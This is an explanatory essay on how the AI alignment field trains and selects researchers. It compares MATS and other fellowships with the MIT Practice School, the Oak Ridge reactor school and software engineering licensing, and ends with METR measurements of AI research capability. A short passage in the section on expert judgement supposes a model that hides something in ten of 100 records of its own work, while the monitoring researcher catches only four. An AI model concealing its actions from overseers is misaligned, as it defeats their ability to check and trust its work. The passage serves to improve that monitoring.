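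Arthur D. Little, the chemist who gave chemical engineering the concept of "unit operations", learned by accident how to run a factory. According to MIT Technology Review's *Diving In* (2016), he joined a Rhode Island paper company in 1884, and six weeks later the two Europeans who understood its new process walked out without fully explaining it. The company put Little, aged 21, in charge of the plant. He worked 15 hours a day, seven days a week, and within six months the plant was profitable.

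In 1915 a committee led by Little recommended that MIT send chemical engineering students into factories, because "one needs to get into the water to learn to swim". The School of Chemical Engineering Practice opened the next year with $300,000 from George Eastman of Kodak, according to MIT Chemical Engineering's *The History of the Practice School*.

MIT supervised its students, whereas the paper company had left Little to cope alone. *The M.I.T. Practice School* (Johnston, Meadowcroft and colleagues, 1994) describes how two MIT staff members lived all year at each host company. Before the students came, the staff collected problems from the company's engineers and turned them into projects that two or three people could finish in four weeks. Each team spent the first week writing a description of its problem and a plan for tackling it. The team defended this plan in front of the client,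 the staff and the other students, and reported on its progress a week later. The staff criticised two drafts of the final report before accepting it. After two projects the students moved to another company and did two more, usually working 60 to 80 hours a week.

One team had to increase the output of a chemical that the company made in batches. One student ran laboratory experiments, another tried to simulate the process on a computer, and a third went through the plant's records. The team gave up on the simulation and concentrated on the process itself. Using the records and simple arithmetic, they found that several steps were unnecessary. The students tested this in the plant around the clock, and the yield went up. They also calculated that the pressure in one column was dropping more than it should, and someone looked inside and found the packing crushed.

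Deciding to drop the simulation took research judgement, and the students found out within four weeks whether they were right. By the end of the semester, each student had made four such decisions and learned how they turned out.

In surveys of the client companies, 90% said they would like another project. This is fairly good evidence that the work was useful, since the companies paid the students' tuition and stipends, although satisfied clients were probably more likely to answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the students learned.

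The supervision was expensive. *MIT School of Chemical Engineering Practice* (Senkan and Vivian, 1980) gives a ratio of about six students to each staff member, and the school took at most 24 students a term. According to MIT Chemical Engineering, rising costs were one reason people questioned the school's value between 1950 and 1980. Its alumni then raised money to save it, and a large gift from David Koch made it secure. Some graduates came back to teach, and two of the four people who wrote the 1994 description had been students at the school before they helped run it.

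### A temporary school at Oak Ridge

In 1980 one of MIT's two stations was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which once had its own school. After the Second World War, most people who understood nuclear reactors worked at a few government sites. Much of what they knew was secret, so universities could not teach it. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology opened in 1950 to prepare engineers and scientists for jobs with the US Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors (*New Courses*, Physics Today, 1951).

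*Implanting a Discipline* (Johnston, 2009), a history of nuclear engineering, counts 46 students in the course's first year and 81 two years later. The course took 12 months, according to ORNL's *75 years of science and technology*, and its graduates had key roles in building the first nuclear submarine, which the Navy launched in 1954.

Oak Ridge relied more on lectures than the MIT school did, so a small group of experts could teach many people at once. Lectures by four physicists also became the first text on reactor theory, which was 71 pages long. A much fuller textbook by Glasstone and Edlund replaced it in 1952, and by 1960 Iowa State University was advertising for someone who knew reactor analysis "at the Glasstone and Edlund level".

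Universities that wanted to start their own courses in the mid-1950s had trouble finding teachers. Andrew Longacre of the University of Illinois warned in 1955 that government laboratories and contractors had taken the few trained people. He thought universities would have to wait or accept inferior staff. They decided not to wait, and according to the historian Johnston, the first teachers had degrees in other kinds of engineering, fairly little industrial experience, and some short courses that traced back to Oak Ridge. Lynn Weaver, an electrical engineer who started the University of Arizona's programme in 1959, had taken one course from an Oak Ridge graduate.

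The Commission closed the school in 1965, after it had taught more than a thousand people. Physics Today's *Reactor school closes* (1965) lists three reasons. Universities could now offer master's degrees and doctorates in the subject, which is a very good reason for a training programme to close. Other countries had also set up similar schools, and foreign students were finding it harder to get funding.

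The school was only partly responsible, because the Commission also spent heavily on nuclear education at universities. Britain had a similar but shorter course, the Harwell Reactor School, from 1955. But Christopher Hinton, who ran the country's industrial nuclear plants, insisted that nuclear power was only an extension of existing engineering. British universities mostly taught nuclear engineering as an extra for people with other engineering degrees, and it did not become a separate discipline as it had in the United States. A temporary school can train the first generation, but someone still has to persuade universities to employ its graduates.

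### What systems engineers credit

The Helix project, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, tried to find out what makes systems engineers effective. Between 2013 and 2017, its researchers interviewed 335 people at 26 organisations. In *Atlas 1.1*, Hutchison, Verma and colleagues (2018) conclude that systems engineers grow mainly through experience, mentoring, and education and training, in that order of importance. A course usually raises ability once, and any further improvement comes from using the material on real work.

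The variety of a person's experience matters as well as its length. It helps to have worked in different organisations, on different kinds of system, and at different stages of a project. Most interviewees also considered mentoring critical. Technical mentors taught them things that were not in textbooks, while other mentors advised them on their careers or explained how the organisation worked. The mentors benefited too, because they could eventually hand over part of their work or prepare a successor.

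These conclusions rest on what people said about themselves and their colleagues, since the researchers did not test how well anyone worked. About two-thirds of the interviewees were senior, and someone who spent five years at university and twenty-five in the job will probably give the job more credit, even if university taught them more per year. The interviews also can't show how many people had the same experience and mentoring but never became good at the work.

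Even so, the ranking fits what happened at Lockheed, where engineers had the written process but did not know how to use it. If the ranking is roughly right, a fellowship gives newcomers the second ingredient but only a little of the first, because most fellows work on a single project.

### The fellowships of 2026

The best-known alignment fellowship is MATS, a non-profit programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the programme's largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and from non-profits such as Redwood Research.

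In 2026 MATS also added an autumn cohort, which brought it to three a year. Its terms have changed quickly:

| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $15,000 in total | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month |
| Computing budget | $12,000 in total | $8,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks |

Fellows also get housing, meals and travel. The computing budget pays for experiments on AI models, and in the winter cohort MATS will give some fellows two and a half times as much for computing as for living expenses. MATS offers some fellows an extension of six months or more at the end of the programme.

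The format resembles the MIT school's in some ways. In winter 2023–24, fellows wrote a research plan and later presented their findings to other fellows and professional researchers. Former fellows graded the plans. A research manager also helped fellows with the project but did not replace the mentor.

An invented case shows how a mentor can help a fellow choose what to test. The fellow has spent three weeks on the chatbot from earlier, which gives up about 20 in 100 correct answers because users object. He wants to spend the remaining nine weeks repeating the test on ten more chatbots. His mentor asks what he would do differently if the new figures were 10 or 30, and he can't think of anything. She suggests that he first spend two days testing whether the chatbot gives in more often when the user claims to be an expert. If it does, he has a clue about the cause and probably a better project,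 and if not, he has lost only two days. After hearing his mentor's question a few times, he may start asking it himself.

A fellow can make only a few decisions like this in twelve weeks, and may leave before anyone knows whether the decisions were right. The MIT students had less time for each project, but they started and finished four.

SPAR is a part-time, remote programme, so people can take part while they study or work, but they get less of a mentor's attention than they would in a shared office. The Astra Fellowship, run by Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, is much closer to MATS. In winter 2023–24 the two programmes ran at the same time and both offered $30 an hour. They competed for some of the same people, including mentors, so adding another fellowship does not necessarily add much supervision.

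Anthropic runs its own fellows programme, in which its researchers supervise people from outside the company. Unlike independent programmes, companies can offer the chance to work on safety methods for commercial models, where a method has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to interviews by MATS, nobody outside the companies that build the most advanced models can study this work. But those companies mostly give such jobs to engineers they already employ, so even a good fellow from outside may never get to do it.

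A company that hires the best of its fellows gains good staff, but universities and public institutes still have to find theirs elsewhere. Company and independent programmes overlap, though, because many MATS mentors work for companies and can hire the fellows they liked.

### What happens to the fellows

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. These numbers are impressive for a programme that lasts about three months, but they depend partly on which alumni MATS was able to count and which applicants it admitted.

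*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni, or 46% of those from the first four programmes, replied to a survey, and that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. That is about 56 people out of roughly 157. Because so many alumni didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. The later figure of 80% is plausible, but a survey with this response rate can't confirm it.

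The second problem is that many fellows were already on their way into the field. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). Of those who answered, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own and 13% said they would have done it with another mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and these are the people whose careers MATS is most likely to have changed.

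As with ARENA, comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. MATS could do this because its mentors already rank their applicants.

In 2025 MATS asked its alumni in a voluntary survey how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 106 are included in the analysis. MATS warns that the respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

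| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Alumni named skills most often, though a lead of two mentions over résumés means very little. The written summary instead says that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. Grouping the answers would better support the summary, because résumés, connections and references together got 75 mentions. All three help a person get a job without necessarily making them better at it.

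The same analysis is also unreliable about employers. Its table lists 94% of the newest group as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, while its text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more across the cohorts. Although the survey is decent evidence that fellows value several different things about MATS, it is a poor guide to where they end up.

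There is a little direct evidence on skill. In winter 2023–24, fellows thought they had improved by 1.93 points out of ten in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste. These self-ratings have the same weaknesses as ARENA's, but it makes sense that taste would improve least in three months. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. The mentors' judgements are more useful because they had watched the fellows work, but nobody recorded their judgements of the same fellows on the first day.

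### Who has time to supervise

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The main finding was that organisations had too few senior researchers who could supervise others. Each one can supervise only a limited number of juniors well, so an organisation may have money for new staff that it cannot use. It then hires only people who need very little supervision, most of whom are already experienced.

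This makes it hard for anyone to become experienced and explains why a mentor's reference is so valuable. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", whereas a known alignment researcher who has worked with someone for three months can say something specific. But even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

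MATS chose the interviewees itself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also runs a mentoring programme, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of mentors. It did find exceptions among large organisations, some of which had enough senior staff to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

In winter 2023–24, MATS was short of money as well as mentor time. Rocket and colleagues call mentor time their limiting constraint, and 95% of mentors said that another fellow would have taken time from their own projects. But Rocket and colleagues also report that MATS did not have enough money to admit all the fellows its mentors wanted. More funding at that point would have produced more supervised fellows without any new mentors.

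Both can be true, because taking a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring a junior researcher. The mentor gets three months of help at someone else's expense and can then stop, while an employer has to pay the new researcher and supervise them for as long as they need it. The shortage probably matters most after the fellowship, when fellows who still need guidance start looking for jobs.

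Research managers have saved mentors little time. The median mentor in that cohort reported gaining four productive hours from them over the whole programme. MIT went further and made supervision a full-time job. Selim Senkan, for example, directed the Oak Ridge station for two years and then returned to the university. An alignment organisation could pay an experienced researcher to do nothing but supervise for a year or two. It would lose some of that person's research, and the supervisor might fall behind in a field that changes every few months, which is a good reason to keep the term short.

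### Researchers, managers and founders

Some people in AI safety object that nearly all this training is for researchers, when organisations also need managers, operations staff and founders. A selective fellowship can reject a good but not outstanding researcher who would make an excellent manager. Later, when an organisation needs a manager, it may promote a trusted researcher with little talent for managing.

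The usual reply is that someone who manages researchers has to understand the research well enough to set priorities. It may be easier to teach a researcher to run a team than to teach an administrator the mathematics. This argument is convincing for people who lead research projects, but much less so for those who handle finance, hiring or relations with government, because those jobs require experience that few young researchers have.

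Fellowships have also produced founders without setting out to. Alumni of MATS have started more than 30 organisations or research teams. One said in an earlier MATS survey that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The autumn 2026 cohort had a separate track for founding organisations and building the field, so MATS evidently accepts part of the objection.

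The interviews from late 2025 suggest that demand is changing too. Organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research programme, but they also increasingly wanted people who could coordinate projects. Most technical organisations expected that within two years they would put more value on people who start new lines of research, as AI systems take over more of the routine work. These people may be the hardest to train through fellowships, since a fellow usually begins by joining the mentor's line of research.

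### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

If mentors are scarce, the most important thing a fellowship produces may be future mentors. A simple model shows how quickly they could multiply:

seniors next year = (1 − *a*) × seniors now + *k* × *p* × *q* × seniors *T* years before next year

Here *a* is the share of senior researchers who leave the field each year, and *k* is the number of fellows each senior researcher trains per year. A share *p* of those fellows stay in the field, and a share *q* of those who stay become mentors *T* years after their fellowship.

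Suppose *a* is 0.1, *k* is 1.2, *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.2 and *T* is 4. A field has 100 seniors today and has been growing steadily at the rate these values imply. Three years ago, which is *T* years before next year, it had about 84 seniors. They trained about 100 fellows, of whom 80 stayed, and 16 of those become mentors next year. Ten of today's seniors leave, so the field has 106 seniors next year, about 6% more than today.

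| Change to the assumptions | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 12 |
| Fellows become mentors after two years instead of four | 8% | 9 |
| 5% of seniors leave each year instead of 10% | 10% | 8 |
| 40% of those who stay become mentors instead of 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Each senior trains 3 fellows a year instead of 1.2 | 19% | 4 |

Training mentors faster helps surprisingly little, because each group of new mentors arrives two years earlier but is no larger. Keeping more of the existing seniors works better, and persuading more fellows to become mentors works better still. The number of seniors grows only if *k* × *p* × *q* is larger than *a*. With the other values unchanged, slightly more than one in ten of the fellows who stay must become mentors. If fewer do, the number of seniors falls, no matter how many fellows find good jobs.

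The inputs *a*, *q* and *T* are guesses, and *p* comes from MATS's own figure for its older alumni. If that figure is too high, it would affect the result, but for this purpose it doesn't matter that some of those alumni would have entered the field anyway.

The value of *k*, 1.2, comes from the summer 2026 cohort, in which 100 mentors had 120 fellows. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a mentor who took part in all of them at the same rate would train 3.6 fellows a year. Using 1.2 as a yearly figure assumes that the average senior mentors in one cohort a year. If only half of seniors mentored, each in one cohort a year, *k* would be 0.6 and growth would stop.

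The ratio of fellows to mentors can clearly be higher. In winter 2023–24, 20 or so MATS mentors supervised 63 fellows, about three each. But the last row of the table assumes that fellows learn just as much when they share a mentor with two others. If they learn less, fewer will become mentors, and some of the gain will disappear. At MIT each supervisor managed six students, but supervising them was the supervisor's whole job.

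The model also leaves out mentors who were never fellows, which is its biggest fault as a forecast. MATS went from about 20 mentors to 100 in two and a half years. At 6% annual growth, it would have had 23. Most of the increase must have come from recruiting researchers who were already experienced, some of them from outside alignment. If ten experienced scientists a year moved into a field with 100 seniors, they would add ten percentage points to its growth in the first year, more than any change in the table except the last.

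These scientists would have to learn what is particular to alignment, but they would already know how to choose a question and supervise a student. American universities first taught nuclear engineering with people like this, such as the electrical engineer in Arizona who had taken one course from an Oak Ridge graduate. Longacre expected them to be inferior, and some probably were. But within about ten years, the universities could offer enough degrees for the Commission to close its own school.

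## Admission tests, examinations and licences

A field has to judge people at least twice, when it decides whom to train and when it tells employers whom to trust. Alignment programmes have concentrated on selecting trainees, because they have many more applicants than places. The older fields did more to guide employers by issuing certificates, and some software engineers in the United States tried to go further and set up a state licence.

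### Certificates

The Certified Safety Professional certificate requires a degree, several years of safety work and then a multiple-choice examination. INCOSE, the systems engineers' society, has three levels of certificate. The lowest requires a test on the society's handbook, the middle one also requires experience and references, and the highest requires senior engineers to review the candidate's career. Hospital ethics consultants can now also take a multiple-choice examination once they have done enough hours of ethics work.

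These certificates show that people know the field's written material or have spent years in it, but it is much less clear that they predict good work. Elm and Goldenson's survey and the ethics consultation trials did not compare people with and without certificates. An examination probably keeps out people who know very little. But the Lockheed engineers who wrote "Provide power supply" on their forms might have done so even if they had memorised the definition of a functional analysis.

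### The software engineering licence

A certificate is usually voluntary, whereas a licence is a state's permission to practise or to use a title. American states license "Professional Engineers". The usual route is an accredited degree, an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a second examination in a specialism, and references from licensed engineers.

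From 1937, Texas required anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence. In June 1998 its licensing board voted to add software engineering to the disciplines it licensed, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM. The board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society to help with the examination. The two societies had worked together since 1993 on making software engineering a profession, with joint projects that included a body of knowledge, a curriculum and a code of ethics.

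Supporters of licensing thought it would come whether or not programmers liked it. *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, a 1999 opinion column in Communications of the ACM, predicted that licensing would spread to most of the country and warned that if computing people stayed out, electrical engineers would write the rules. This had more or less happened to computer engineers, who in most states had to take electrical engineering examinations.

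ACM's council opposed licensing in May 1999. ACM at first stayed on the joint committee to work on the body of knowledge, but withdrew in June 2000 because the council had come to believe that the Texas request was starting to dominate the committee's work. ACM (2002) explained that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give such an assurance.

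A task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of older safety methods, raised more practical objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. The fundamentals examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying these would take time away from computer science. Examiners revised their papers about every three years, which was too slow for computing. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective marking, and the task force doubted that such questions could test skill with safety-critical software. Nearly all states also exempted engineers who worked for companies, so almost nobody who wrote safety-critical software would need the licence.

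Some members of an earlier ACM panel wanted to start licensing anyway, hoping it would help the field mature. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* reports that the council thought the possible harm outweighed this benefit. The members had a point, since systems engineers taught their subject for decades before they agreed on a body of knowledge. But licensing people in an unfinished subject may mislead everyone who relies on them, while teaching it misleads only the students at worst.

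The dispute was also about who could use the word "engineer". Canadian engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. Teachers at Rice University in Texas renamed their software engineering course "software construction", and joked in Communications of the ACM that they hoped this would not break construction industry rules.

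The IEEE Computer Society carried on without ACM. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) reports in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that it developed the examination with the Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the Texas board. From 2007 the four also campaigned for licensing with NCEES, the council that runs the examinations for the states. Texas had stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, so applicants had to sit an examination in another discipline until the software engineering one was ready. Laplante, in *Safe and secure software systems*, expected at least ten states to require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably every state within a few years after that.

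The US licensing examination in software engineering began in 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering. In February 2018 the board of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) decided to end the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

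NCEES's director of examinations, Tim Miller, told NSPE that people with software engineering degrees were not taking the fundamentals examination either. He said that if state boards don't regulate a profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". IEEE-USA InSight also names the fundamentals examination as an obstacle. The task force had raised both problems more than ten years before the first sitting.

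ACM's opposition probably mattered less than the exemption for company employees. Even with ACM's support, a programmer at a software company would have had to spend months studying thermodynamics for a licence that neither the law nor her employer required. System safety engineers were in a much better position because military contracts required their work.

A licence for alignment researchers would have the same problems. Many of them work for companies, so the usual exemption for employees would cover them, and ARENA's experience suggests that an examination revised every three years would be out of date for most of that time. A narrower credential for outside auditors of AI companies is more plausible, since the companies have at least promised to hire some. An examination could test whether auditors know which records to ask for, but it would be harder to test whether they can tell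 when a company's own tests are too easy.

### When experience produces judgement

If an examination can't measure judgement, the obvious alternative is to ask experienced people who has it. This works only if their own judgement is reliable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust such judgement. Kahneman was known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, whereas Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one good plan and acted on it without comparing alternatives.

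Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues about what is going on or what will happen next.
2. The person has had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price,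 the price would already reflect it.

An assessor's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of the assessment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients. They use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments like this, in which people are likely to learn the wrong lesson.

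A person can be skilled at one task and not at another that looks similar. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. So it makes little sense to ask whether an alignment researcher has good judgement in general. The table applies the two conditions to some of the tasks alignment researchers do. The entries are rough, and researchers could reasonably dispute several.

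| Task | Are there regular patterns? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a training run failed | Yes | Yes, often within hours |
| Spotting ambiguous questions in a test | Yes | Yes, if a colleague checks |
| Predicting the result of next week's experiment | To some extent | Yes |
| Choosing a research direction for several years | Weak ones at best | No |
| Judging whether a safety method will work on much more capable models | Unknown | Not until such models exist |
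| Judging whether a model is hiding something | Unknown | Often misleading |

The last task most resembles the typhoid doctor's. Suppose a researcher reads 100 records of a model's work, and the model has concealed something in ten of them. She flags four, and an investigation confirms all four. Nobody discovers the other six, so she believes she has a perfect record when she has caught only 40%. Her confidence will grow with experience even if her skill does not. Colleagues could fix this by planting records they know to be deceptive and telling her afterwards which ones she missed.

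Choosing a research direction is harder to practise, because the result takes years and nobody sees what the other direction would have produced. A mentor can still give fellows practice at part of it. A fellow who runs two experiments a week and writes down a prediction before each one will have 24 predictions to check by the end of a twelve-week fellowship. This is decent practice at predicting results, but it won't show him which experiments were worth doing. Mentors could also follow the researchers who studied nurses, and ask experienced people about particular projects they dropped and what they noticed first.

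Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists college admissions officers and personnel selectors among the occupations in which experienced people perform badly. One likely reason is that selectors see how the people they chose turn out but seldom learn how those they rejected would have done.

### What predicted admission to MATS

The best data on selection in alignment come from MATS (2026), a 10 May 2026 analysis of five cohorts. It names no author, but it uses applicants' records and calls the programme's scoring system "ours", so it is presumably MATS's own work, prepared to help design the autumn 2026 admissions.

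In summer 2026, a language model scored the applications of people who wanted to do experimental research. Research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The programme passed about 600 of the 2,200 applicants on to mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. In earlier cohorts, mentors had mostly reviewed their own applicants from the start.

Applicants also took a commercial coding test, CodeSignal. The analysis uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the test predicted admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. If the admitted applicants scored 80 and 60 and the rejected ones 70, 50 and 40, the admitted applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A test that predicted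 admission no better than chance would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the results for three cohorts. The correlation in the table can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means fellows with higher test scores got neither better nor worse mentor ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
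|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Test scores predicted who was admitted, partly because reviewers could see them, but did not predict how well mentors thought the fellows did afterwards. The average correlation between scores and mentors' ratings was about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so any positive link among the fellows was probably very weak. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

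### How selection can hide a useful test

That recommendation may be wrong, because the correlations include only people who were admitted. In the invented example below, six people apply for three places. Each has a coding score and a research score, and the two skills matter equally, so the total measures exactly how well each person would do. The programme admits the three people with the highest totals.

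| Applicant | Coding | Research | Total | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 8 | 14 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 7 | 2 | 9 | No |
| E | 4 | 4 | 8 | No |
| F | 1 | 6 | 7 | No |

The correlation between coding score and performance is about 0.5 among all six applicants but exactly zero among the three who got in. C got in with a low coding score only because her research score was so high, and A got in with a low research score only because he codes so well, so the two skills offset each other among those admitted. The AUC of the coding score for admission is 6/9, or 0.67. The example therefore reproduces both parts of the MATS result with a test that does predict performance among all applicants.

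Suppose the programme looks at its three fellows, concludes that the coding test is useless, and selects on research alone. It then admits B, C and F instead of A, B and C, and average performance falls from 12.7 to 11.

Nobody knows how much of this happened at MATS. The coding test could be useless for predicting research performance, or it could already be screening out the applicants who would have done poorly. MATS acknowledges the problem when discussing a different test. Its *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the 2026 application scores with results on a five-hour engineering test for applicants to a group of mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The correlation was only 0.05, but the 87 people who finished the test had already passed several rounds of selection.

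A little evidence also supports the coding test. In summer 2026 the programme sent 14 applicants to mentors because of their coding scores. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. This shows that mentors wanted some of the applicants advanced for their coding scores, but not yet that those applicants did well.

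### What the mentors' ratings measure

The application as a whole predicted ratings somewhat better than the coding test alone. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education, technical background and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. (The accompanying text gives a figure of less than 25%, which does not match the table.) Some of this is chance, because each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data. Among 55 people, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 13% of the variation on average. But the application would probably have explained more if the rejected applicants had also taken part. About a quarter is a reasonable rough estimate for admitted fellows.

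The unexplained part may come from the project, the mentor, chance or the ratings themselves. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. If these four scores were unrelated, no single factor would explain much more than 25% of their variation. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one factor explains between 60% and 69%, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.5 between any two scores.

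The analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor forms one general impression and lets it influence every score. This explanation is likely but not certain, because people who are good at research may also know more about AI safety. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to what a particular fellow needs to work on. Some fellows had more than one rating, and comparing these instead of averaging them would show how much mentors agree.

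The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for four cohorts, although the selection process changed during that time, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The analysis suggests that the pool of applicants limits how good the fellows can be. Another explanation is that mentors compare each fellow with the others they have met. If all the fellows improved, mentors would expect more for a seven, and the average would not change.

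Other measures don't agree with the ratings much either. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that grades for fellows' research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings in three cohorts (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06), and hardly at all with later publications. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation helped applicants get in, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that this added nothing to what reviewers' scores already predicted. That study covered one cohort and looked only at the type of referee, not at what the letters said.

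### Drawing lots near the line

The application score seems to identify people whom mentors won't want. Applicants near the bottom of the group that reached the mentors almost never got a place. Fine ranking among the best fifth is "largely guesswork", according to the analysis.

If so, MATS would lose little by drawing lots among applicants near the cutoff. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. It could have made 90 offers as usual and drawn lots among the remaining 93 people for the other 30. Mentors would still get only fellows they had ranked. A year later, MATS could set the winners and losers of the draw the same research task and mark their work blind. This would be a fairer comparison than one between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place, because only chance would have decided who got in. A single cohort could reveal only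 a large effect, but MATS could combine several.

Somebody would have to write the research task, and MATS has started. Nearly 400 applicants in summer 2026 took a test of research taste in which they evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. Test scores barely correlated with application scores, so the test apparently measures something the application does not. Whether that is research taste is not yet known, because there are no mentor ratings for that cohort.

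MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 for applicants in the top grade. Perhaps AI systems can do this kind of evaluation well, or perhaps answers that merely read well get high marks. A programme that wants to measure applicants' own taste will have to supervise the test. If fellows will do their research with AI systems anyway, it may be more useful to let all applicants use them and see who gives better answers than the AI system alone.

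## What to teach when AI systems do much of the research

A chemical engineer who learned to calculate evaporation in 1920 could still use the calculation when she retired. The founders of older engineering fields had decades to improve their courses, and their students could expect the work they trained for to exist when they graduated. Alignment may have neither advantage, because AI systems are quickly getting better at doing the research.

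### How fast the work is changing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons would grow by about 70% during a 12-week fellowship and tenfold during a one-year master's degree, from 27 hours to almost seven working weeks.

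The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

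AI systems also help build better AI systems. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

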